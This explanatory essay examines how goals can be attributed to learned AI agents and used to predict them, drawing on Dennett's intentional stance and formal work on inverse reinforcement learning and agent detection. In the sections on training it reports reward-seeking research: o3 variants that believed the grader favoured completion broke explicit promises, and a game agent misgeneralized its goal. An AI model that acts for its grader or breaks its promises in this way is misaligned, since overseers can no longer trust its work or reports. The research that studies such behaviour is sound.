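# Predicting what a learned AI agent will do from the goals attributed to it

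## What it means to predict an agent from its goals

Goal attribution means saying that a system wants some outcome in order to explain or predict what it does. People do this to each other constantly. Someone who knows that a colleague is hungry and sees her pick up her coat at noon can guess that she is going out to eat, without knowing anything about her nervous system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and it is easy to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini model "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it really uses another. The programmer adds the right tool to the prompt and tries again, which often works.

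*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls beliefs, intentions and goals the most natural abstractions for predicting agents. Its reason is that when an agent behaves as if it has a goal, an observer has reasonable grounds to predict what it will do in new situations, including ones that nobody could test thoroughly. A record of past actions alone does not provide those grounds. Goals are hard to attribute to today's AI agents because the agents learn their behaviour in training and nobody writes their goals down.

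### A courier robot

Suppose a delivery robot in a town with a grid of streets must reach an office four blocks east and two blocks north. The shortest routes have four moves east and two moves north, in any order. There are 15 such routes (the number of ways to choose which two of the six moves go north), and all are equally good.

The robot also needs to recharge. Delivering a parcel is worth 10 to it if the parcel is on time and 4 if it is late, and keeping the battery from running out is worth some amount *w* that an observer does not know. On most days the two goals do not conflict. When the battery is low, the robot can deliver on time or recharge first, but not both.

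The delivery robot in *Prototypical Applications*, a textbook chapter, receives its goals as an input, along with preferences that determine when it must give up one goal for another. The courier here learned to deliver and to recharge in training. It has no such input, and no line of its software contains *w*.

### Agents, beliefs and policies

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting. The definition is broad enough to include both a thermostat and a whole society. The chapter treats an agent's having purposes as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application. A drug-sniffing dog is worth modelling as purposive, while in other applications a dog can be modelled as part of the environment. An agent also doesn't have to know its own preferences. A thermostat has a preference for a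 pleasant room embedded in it but presumably doesn't know this.

An agent's goals predict very little unless we also know its beliefs about the world. If a courier robot's battery gauge is stuck at "full", the robot will drive past the charger however much it values its battery. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets us predict the third.

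A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. Someone who could read the courier's policy would not need its goals to predict what it will do. But a learned agent's policy is stored in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model typically has billions of weights, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes them as "unfathomable to the engineer". Goals compress the policy into a form that a person can use.

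### Goals as numbers

A goal can be as simple as an outcome to reach. When an agent's goals can conflict, an observer also needs to know how much each one counts to predict what the agent will do. Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4, so the agent prefers a certain vanilla at 5. It would give up the vanilla for a 70% chance of chocolate, which is worth 5.6.

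Utility in this sense measures whatever the agent desires. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns against defining it as pleasure or welfare, since people can act consistently on desires that harm them. The courier's 10, 4 and *w* are utilities of this kind, and a low *w* would not be a mistake by the robot. The three numbers determine the robot's trade-off weight, which is how much of one goal it will give up for a given amount of the other.

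A reward function also assigns numbers, but to single steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a rule that gives a number to each combination of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The agent's total reward is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward for the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action is optimal in a situation if no other action leads to a higher expected total, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

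The optimal set contains every action or route that serves a given goal at least as well as any other. For the courier with a full battery, it is the 15 shortest routes. A policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal under Skalse and Abate's definition, whatever probability it gives each one. A courier that always drives east first and one that tosses a coin at every corner can therefore serve the goal equally well.

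### Choosing with errors

Real agents do not pick the best option every time, so most methods for predicting choices, or for inferring goals from them, allow for mistakes. The usual device is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality. It gives option *a*, with utility U(*a*), the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, U(b))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options available. In a task with many steps, U(*a*) stands for the expected total reward after taking *a* and then acting optimally. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches a perfectly optimal one.

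In the ice cream example, chocolate has a utility of 8 and vanilla 5. With β = 1, the odds in favour of chocolate are exp(8 − 5), or about 20 to 1, so the agent picks chocolate about 95% of the time. With β = 0.1, it picks chocolate about 57% of the time. The odds depend only on the difference between the utilities, multiplied by β, so two flavours with equal utilities are equally likely to be chosen at any β. That is an assumption of the model, because an agent that always took the left-hand tub when the utilities were equal would satisfy its preferences just as well.

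For choices between two options, the formula is known as the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes its use, commonly with β fixed at 1, to model the people who compare AI outputs during training. The formula can be interpreted as describing an agent that estimates each option's utility with some random error and then chooses the option with the highest estimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists stronger justifications, including a model in which an agent must spend energy to find out which option is best. But it also objects that random noise cannot account for all the ways humans fail to act optimally. A systematic bias, for example, produces errors that are not random, and so would the courier's stuck gauge.

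### Why nobody can look the goal up

*Agents Situated in Environments* points out that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. That is true enough for a thermostat, but training weakens the connection. The developer supplies a training signal, such as a reward for each parcel delivered, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. This procedure produces a policy without writing a goal into it in readable form.

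A learned agent may not have internally represented goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts a policy as planning towards such goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The goal is relatively easy to locate in systems that have separate learned components for predicting the future and for scoring it. The paper treats how far a single undivided network does anything similar as an open question. An observer can still attribute goals to an agent to predict its behaviour while that question is unresolved.

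If a learned agent does pursue a goal, that goal may not be what the training signal rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can end up with a goal the developer didn't want. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what the developer wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the objective may be good, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it in training. The standard example is a video-game agent that was trained to collect a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward as long as the coin was there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that such an agent pursues the wrong goal competently, so good performance in training is not evidence against misgeneralization.

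Sometimes the agent learns to pursue the signal itself. A language model in training has a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards proper work, a model that aims to score well with the grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. For a version from late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded completion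 broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the copy with the opposite belief. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence therefore seems to have grown during training, and an observer who watched only cases where the grader rewarded what the developer preferred would have seen no sign of it.

### Four sources of an attribution

An observer can get a goal from the training signal, from the agent's behaviour, from its own answers, or from its internal workings.

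The training signal helps narrow down which goals an agent might have learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* proposes as a rule of thumb that policies are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Usually, though, many goals are correlated with reward, and the paper allows that a policy may learn several at once, some intended and some not. Treating the training signal itself as the goal does not help much either. Smith and colleagues consider "reduce training loss" (make fewer errors by the training measure) as a drive for language models, and compare it to the idea that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Animals think about food, danger and mates, not fitness. Biologists can take those drives for granted, so they can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the beliefs and the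 drives are both in doubt, which leaves only its actions to reason from.

Behaviour is the source with the most mathematics behind it. Inferring a reward function from observed actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a compact version of the task, in which a program is given part of an agent's path and infers its desires, beliefs and destination. The program has to assume that agents follow roughly the shortest path to their destinations, and it chooses only from a preset list of goals and beliefs. Even with these constraints, the early part of a path fits several explanations. A courier that has driven two blocks east might be heading for the office or many other places.

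Watching the courier drive further would settle its destination, but even a complete path leaves some doubt about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the courier's arrival at the office fits "reach the office", "reach the office by noon" and "reach the office with some charge left" equally well. The observer's choice among these goals makes no difference to the prediction on an ordinary day, but it does when the battery is low.

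One way to learn an agent's preferences is to ask, but the evidence is mixed on whether the preferences it states match those its choices reveal. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, after being fine-tuned to make choices with particular weights on particular attributes, could report those weights with some accuracy. Models without this fine-tuning gave reports almost entirely unrelated to the new weights, so the accurate reports were not educated guesses. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters that made choices well in line with their assigned preferences but scored worse than chance on how faithfully they reported them. Faithful reports appeared only at 32 billion parameters.

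In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) ran a harder test that is also closer to what a predictor needs. They had ten models describe themselves, gave each description to other models, and checked whether those readers then made the same choices as the model that wrote it on 110 two-option questions. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, a fresh copy of a model matched the original at 0.979, and unrelated models matched each other at about 0.89. Reading the self-descriptions did not improve on that 0.89 on average, though Babu and colleagues point out that the descriptions may still have been accurate. Giving readers a plain list of the other model's answers raised the match to between 0.955 and 0.960, but the list covered the same questions as the test. Descriptions did work for models that had received an explicit written policy about what to prefer, which is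 roughly the situation of an agent whose goals somebody wrote down.

In principle, a model's internal workings are the most direct source of evidence about its goals. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two open-weight models pairs of tasks, worked out a utility for each task from the choices, and searched the models' internal activity for a pattern that tracked those utilities. The pattern predicted utilities for tasks it had not been fitted to, with correlations of about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in the other model. In Gemma, strengthening the pattern on one task and weakening it on the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, which is good evidence that the pattern helps determine the choice. However, the researchers needed observed choices to find the pattern, so this source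 is not independent of behaviour. The preferences also changed with the persona. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the utilities predicted from the same pattern were higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, so a goal read from a model's internals may belong only to the character it is playing at the time.

### Four kinds of prediction

An observer who has settled on a goal for the courier can use it to make different kinds of prediction. "It will drive east at the next corner" predicts the exact action, and a single turn north refutes it. "It will not set off west" is weaker because it only rules out an action, but the delivery goal strongly supports it when the battery is full, because no shortest route starts west. "The parcel will reach the office" predicts the final result and leaves the route open. "It will start east on seven trips out of ten" assigns probabilities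 to actions, and no single trip can confirm or refute it.

A goal can support some of these predictions and not others. The goal of reaching the office by a shortest route does not determine which of the 15 the robot will take, so an observer who wants to predict the exact route needs another fact about the robot, such as a habit of driving east first. When the battery is low, the observer needs some idea of *w* to predict whether the parcel will be on time.

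Much of the evidence about language models consists of probabilities, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The 87% and 9% in the promise experiment are examples. Babu and colleagues also put each question to a model repeatedly, with the two options in both orders, and compared how often each answer came up. Recording only the more common answer would hide the difference between a model that chooses the first option 55% of the time and one that chooses it 95% of the time.

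## The intentional stance and the conditions under which it predicts

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the intentional stance as one of three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the physical details, assumes that the system has a certain design, and predicts that it will behave as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates the design stance with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the observer then has to use the physical stance.

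An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what is reasonable for such an agent. The main example in *Intentional Systems* is a chess computer. The best programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was to work out a good move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett recommends the stance when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for its goals and when predicting it from its physics or design is impractical. A learned agent clearly meets the second condition, since nobody designed its policy, but it is harder to say whether it meets the first.

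*True Believers* sets out the method in four steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what desires it ought to have on the same grounds, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett says the observer should attribute every true belief that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones, which for people include survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The observer can also attribute false beliefs and harmful desires, but each one needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination.

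An observer can quickly apply the recipe to the courier. It has driven around the town for months, so it knows where the charger is. Its gauge reads low, so it believes its battery is low. Its developers trained it to deliver and to recharge, so presumably it wants to do both. It will therefore head for the office or the charger, not the park. The observer can't learn *w* from the recipe, and so can't yet say which the courier will choose.

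### Half a dozen good moves

In chess, too, the intentional stance usually narrows the options without identifying the exact move. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. An opponent who assumes that the computer plays sensibly can ignore the rest. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a slightly different estimate, that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three. If the three are equally likely, a guess will be right one time in three, compared with one in 30 for somebody who knows only the rules. The stance predicts an exact move only when one option is clearly best, as when a player has a single way out of trouble.

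The same is true outside chess. Dennett concedes that nobody can use the stance to predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech. But an observer can be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

Dennett also listed ways such predictions can fail. The observer may be wrong about the computer's information or goals. The goals may not favour any one move. The observer may be a weaker player than the computer and so unable to work out its move, which is now normal for anyone facing a chess program. The program may also have a flaw that nobody could foresee by asking what a good player would do.

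*Real Patterns* explains why a method with so many exceptions can still be worth using. Dennett describes a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars, with some dots changed at random. "Black and white bars, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of all 900 dots, which for him is enough to make the bars a real pattern. He then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series like this. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many exceptions. Brown has found some order in the exceptions and is wrong only about 5% of the time, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both make money as long as they choose odds that suit their error rates.

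A goal attribution is a pattern of the kind Jones uses. Someone who predicts that the courier will deliver on time will sometimes be wrong, but can accept these errors if they know roughly how often they occur. However, Jones learned his error rate from earlier items, and he cannot rely on that rate if a different process produces the next ones.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals can take far less effort than calculating it from the underlying rules. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. The rule predicts the grid perfectly, but predicting a single chess move with it would require calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realises that the grid is playing chess can look for White's best move and expect the computer to play it. This prediction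 may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine.

### The argument

Dennett does not set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. The system is close to rational, so it does what serves its desires if its beliefs are true.
2. Its beliefs are roughly the ones it ought to have in its situation, so an observer can work them out from the situation.
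3. Its desires are roughly the ones it ought to have given its purpose or history, so an observer can work those out too.
4. The system will therefore do what serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Critics have attacked all three premises. Some also doubt that people predict each other in this way at all.

### Inventing goals to fit

If an observer may attribute any goal, the assumption of rationality rules out no behaviour. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them gave us no new predictive power. Attributing beliefs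 and desires to people, animals and computers often lets us predict behaviour that we have no other practical way to predict.

That reply seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick, another philosopher, imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics and would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett answers that Martians who saw only the movements would not know that a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have used countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords with the same effect on the market. In his view, observers can choose whether to take the stance, but it is an objective fact whether it works.

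Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test: the attribution must unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing distinctive in common. An animal may look for food in many ways and in response to many different signals. A physiologist would probably find nothing that sets all these episodes apart from the rest of the animal's behaviour, but "it is looking for food" connects them and supports new predictions. A thermostat fails this test because it always responds to the same condition in the same way. The courier would pass if it also found its way around roadworks and tried the back door when the front was locked.

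Both tests still require an independent idea of what the system is after. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that the intentional stance requires prior knowledge of which goals are likely. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a method with a similar requirement, the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis. The analyst first specifies the system's goal, using constraints from outside the behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal for some possible goal. The analyst then describes the environment as the system encounters it, adds a few assumptions about the system's limits, such as a short memory, and derives the best behaviour. Observation can now show that the prediction is wrong. An observer who instead explains each of the courier's turns with a new desire, such as liking shade or disliking dogs, makes no prediction that observation could contradict.

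### Agents that make mistakes

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argues that Dennett's method cannot account for ordinary irrationality. One of his examples is an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Everybody understands this explanation, but an ideally rational agent would not have forgotten. Another example is a man with a severe allergy to chocolate who stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, then buys it and eats it. If an agent's desires are the ones it ought to have, we can't even say he wanted the chocolate.

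Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, we look for a missing belief or a different desire before we question the agent's rationality. If the failures continue, we give up the intentional stance and rely on what we have learned about the agent's patterns of response, as he thinks we sometimes do with the insane. Stich says this is wrong about everyday cases. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him of two cents.

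An alternative is to describe agents with particular defects, such as a bad memory, and find out which description best predicts a given person's behaviour. Stich calls this the soft line and thinks it clearly better than insisting on ideal rationality. Dennett was wary of it, and compared setting a permissible level of error to adding a chess rule that allows up to *k* illegal moves per game. He later accepted, in a passage Stich quotes, that people correct their predictions with generalisations learned from experience, but he insisted that these generalisations rest on an assumption of rationality.

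The soft line seems right for someone who only wants good predictions. A chess player who knows that her opponent forgets about knights can predict his blunder, whichever stance that knowledge belongs to. The noisy-choice model is a simple version of the soft line, since it keeps the goal and adds an error rate.

Stich argues that people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves, not with an ideal. They can easily interpret the kinds of mistake they make themselves, he says, but struggle with strange ones. If he is right, learned agents will be hard for people to interpret. Suppose every charger in the courier robot's training stood under a blue sign, and the robot, its battery almost empty, now drives past a charger under a green sign. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, so an observer might well conclude that the robot doesn't care about its battery.

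Dennett declined to define "rational." Datteri quotes his answer to the question of what rationality is, "I don't say," and points out that an observer cannot get a precise prediction from "it will do the most rational thing" without specifying the possible actions and a way to score their consequences.

An observer can also attribute beliefs and desires without assuming rationality. Suppose that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its dock is in the kitchen. Datteri suggests that an observer could apply the rule that when the robot wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. This gives the same prediction as assuming rationality. But the observer could equally adopt a rule that the robot turns away from the kitchen under certain conditions, and the same beliefs and desires would then lead to a quite different prediction.

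### The man under the tree

Beliefs and desires are also hard to infer separately. Dennett illustrates this with a man standing under a tree. His standing there suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. The courier presents the same problem, because either a stuck gauge or a low *w* would send it past the charger.

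Dennett replies that the circle breaks in the long run because an agent's beliefs and desires are, in general, the ones it ought to have. He justifies this by appeal to evolution, imagining travellers on a distant planet whose inhabitants could be arbitrarily unlike humans. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, they will respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can find out what is dangerous and useful to the creatures, and from this estimate which goals they should have and how much weight each should get. They can then start from these desires to work out the creatures' beliefs.

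Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal with many foods to choose from may do well to treat anything that resembles a food that once made it ill as poisonous, even though most of the beliefs it forms this way are false. This is a serious problem for the rule of attributing true beliefs, because an observer who followed it would wrongly expect the animal to eat a harmless lookalike. The observer would predict better by asking which mistakes would be harmful to the animal.

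Two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit an agent's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepts this in principle but considers the chance negligible in practice for humans, whose behaviour is so varied and so closely connected to their surroundings. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer coded text leaves a smaller chance that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both work.

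### Whether people predict this way

The philosophers Adam Morton and Kristin Andrews have argued that everyday prediction rarely relies on attributing beliefs and desires. Some familiar cases support this. A regular customer expects a café to open at eight because it always has, and drivers expect each other to stop at red lights without wondering what anybody wants.

Dennett thinks that we use the intentional stance so habitually that we overlook it. He asks why it would be a bad idea to let individual Oxford colleges create and grant degrees whenever they saw fit. Most people can foresee the trouble by thinking about what everyone involved would then have reason to do. Both sides could be right, because past behaviour is a good guide when circumstances repeat, as in the café, but is no help with an arrangement that nobody has tried, as with the colleges.

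Experiments with robots could show whether attributing mental states improves people's predictions, but most measure something else. Datteri reviews several of these studies, including the most developed questionnaire, by Marchesi and colleagues in 2019. People view 34 short photo sequences of a humanoid robot called iCub and move a slider between two descriptions of each. In one sequence, iCub leans over during a card game, and the descriptions are that it was trying to cheat and that it was briefly unbalanced. The score measures how readily a person describes the robot in mental terms, but not what that person expects iCub to do next or whether the expectation would be correct. Other studies in the review measure brain activity, or whether people follow a robot's gaze. Datteri also quotes Thellman and Ziemke's 2020 remark that nobody had yet studied people's ability to predict robots from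 assumptions about what the robots perceive. Their own study was one of the few to examine this ability.

An experiment with infants came closer to testing expectations. As Datteri describes it, Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach a target, then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball followed the same curved path than when it went straight, although they had seen only the curved path before. They had apparently expected the ball to take the shortest available route to its goal. This is good evidence that people start forming expectations from goals early in life, at least where rationality means only taking the shortest path. The experiment did not measure how accurate such expectations are for a machine that learned its behaviour.

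### Systems without an evolved purpose

Dennett named only three grounds for attributing beliefs and desires: survival needs, regularities in behaviour, and the assumption of good design. A learned AI system has no evolved need to survive or reproduce from which an observer could infer its other goals. Training is the nearest equivalent to natural selection. It gives some reason to expect competent behaviour in situations like those in training, but it is a poorer guide to the goal that behaviour serves. An observer who asked what the video-game agent ought to want would have wrongly concluded that it wanted the coin.

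Language models are also difficult to predict because they can play many characters, whose preferences may differ, as Gilg and colleagues found. The intentional stance may work well once the observer knows which character the model is playing, since a character with definite desires is often easy to predict. But the observer must also predict which character the model will play, and the character's own desires do not determine that. McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking is also less reassuring here, because text from several characters is like a set of messages in different codes. Such text may leave room for rival interpretations even though a widely used model produces vastly more of it than any person.

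A model's statements about itself are also weaker evidence than human testimony. Dennett held that people's assertions generally indicate their beliefs, because a capacity to communicate would not have spread unless it mostly transmitted truths. Language models did not acquire language in that way, and in the experiment by Babu and colleagues, their self-descriptions did not, on average, help other models predict their choices. Even for people, Dennett warns, language can make desires look more exact than they are. In his example, a customer who orders baked beans is asked how many and has to name a number, although the original desire was for no particular number. A model that must choose between two options on a questionnaire may be in the same position.

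AI systems are, however, easier to interpret than people in one respect, because an experimenter can change a model's beliefs and see what happens to its choices. Højmark and colleagues did this with their invented documents about the grader. Because the copies they compared were otherwise alike, the difference in behaviour was evidence about what the model was pursuing. The courier's owner could run a similar test by fitting a gauge that is known to work and letting the battery run down. If the robot still drove past the charger, a stuck gauge could not be the explanation, and a low *w* would become more likely.

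## Testing whether a goal attribution adds predictive power

The claim that the courier robot wants to reach the office could mean three different things. The goal may fit what the robot has done, meaning that an agent with that goal could have behaved that way. It may also compress the robot's behaviour, so that the goal plus a few details is shorter to write down than the behaviour itself. Or we may be able to use it to forecast behaviour that nobody has observed yet, which is what a predictor needs.

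A trip of six moves, each in one of four directions, has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible routes, so recording one trip takes 12 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). Only 15 of those routes are shortest routes to the office, so someone who knows the goal can record one of them in about 3.9 bits. Naming the office takes another 10 bits if the town has about 1,000 addresses, but we name it only once. Naming the goal therefore saves space from the second trip onwards.

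Suppose the courier robot always drives four blocks east and then two north. Those six moves, written down once, describe every trip, so the fixed route compresses the record better than the goal does. If roadworks then close a street on the route, the fixed route doesn't predict what the robot will do instead. The goal suggests that it will drive round the roadworks, but someone would have to watch it to check.

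### Almost any behaviour fits some goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's workings are consistent with some beliefs and goals, not whether attributing them predicts its behavior successfully. They assume that the observer knows the system's internal states and how inputs change them. The observer tries to interpret each state as a set of probabilities about some hidden feature of the world. The interpretation is consistent if every input changes those probabilities according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The system counts as an agent if each of its outputs is also the best action given those probabilities and some reward function.

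Biehl and Virgo's worked example is a machine whose entire internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is higher. They show that the number can be read as the machine's probability that a hidden condition holds, and that the machine then solves a decision problem from 1978 optimally. The hidden condition does not have to exist, and the machine never receives the problem's rewards. An agent in this sense can be entirely wrong about its surroundings as long as its beliefs and actions are consistent with each other.

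In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider a system's behaviour but not its internal states. They define behaviour as the probability of each action after every possible history. To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer imagines an environment that sends the system inputs and sometimes registers a success without the system seeing it. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment.

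Every system has a permissible attribution, because in an environment where success never comes, all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. Requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one excludes this trivial attribution, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic system has another attribution that meets the requirement. For any fixed rule, even a pointless one such as driving round the car park all day, there is an environment where success comes with probability 3/4 at each step until the system breaks the rule, and never after that. A system that keeps to the rule is certain to succeed eventually. Any other system might break the rule before its first success, so it is less likely to succeed.

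Systems that act at random do not meet the requirement. Acting at random is equivalent to picking a fixed rule at random, and at least one of those rules must do as well as the random pick, so acting at random is never the only best policy. A random system can meet the requirement if its memory is limited. The second paper gives a version of a known puzzle about a driver who wants to turn off at the second of many identical exits but cannot remember passing any. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2, so his only best policy is to toss a coin at each exit.

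A system usually has many permissible attributions, which can differ greatly, and some are misleading about what the system believes. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that wants only one success and cannot tell whether it has had it. Nine times out of ten, it succeeds at once and arrives in a place where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it fails and arrives in an identical-looking place where only action B would bring its first success. The best agent always chooses B, because if it is in the other place, it has already succeeded. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the agent believed it was in the less likely place.

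These results show that a goal's fit with a system's behaviour is almost no evidence that the goal will help predict that behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they doubt it would often be useful to say that an agent believes it must act exactly as it does.

### Agents and devices

To find out whether a goal attribution is useful, an observer can compare it with a description that mentions no goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison with probabilities. A device, in their terms, is a system described by a rule that leads directly from what it has perceived and done to its next action. An agent is a system described by what it is trying to achieve, from which the observer works out its actions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

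$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

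Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every rule based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. These two inputs can combine in 24 ways, and the triangle has four possible moves in each case, which gives about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and assumed that the triangle usually took one of the best moves towards its balloon but sometimes made a mistake. They then steered the triangle themselves. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the moves, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

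| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

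For the direct trip to a balloon, the difference of 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout trip also favoured an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach through simple reactions. When the triangle changed balloons, assuming a single fixed goal predicted its moves worse than assuming no goal. The formula gave a 92% probability that the random triangle was a device, but this only compares two poor descriptions. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either.

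McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to this approach, because it implies that no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other deterministic systems. The challenge would be decisive if the observer allowed every conceivable goal, but Orseau and colleagues allowed only four, and running in circles served none of them. More generally, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. A goal that copies the behaviour move by move would then need a program about as long as a list of the moves, so it would have no advantage over that list.

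That solution creates a new problem. A device's program could itself contain a planner, so the agent description could never be shorter by more than the planner's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, but they accept that the answer still depends on the observer's background knowledge and starting assumptions.

Their score measures a kind of forecasting. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of each move given the earlier ones, so a hypothesis gets credit only for predicting each move before it is observed. But every move came from the same maze with the balloons in the same places. Moving a balloon halfway through a trip would have been a harder test of whether the triangle was heading for it.

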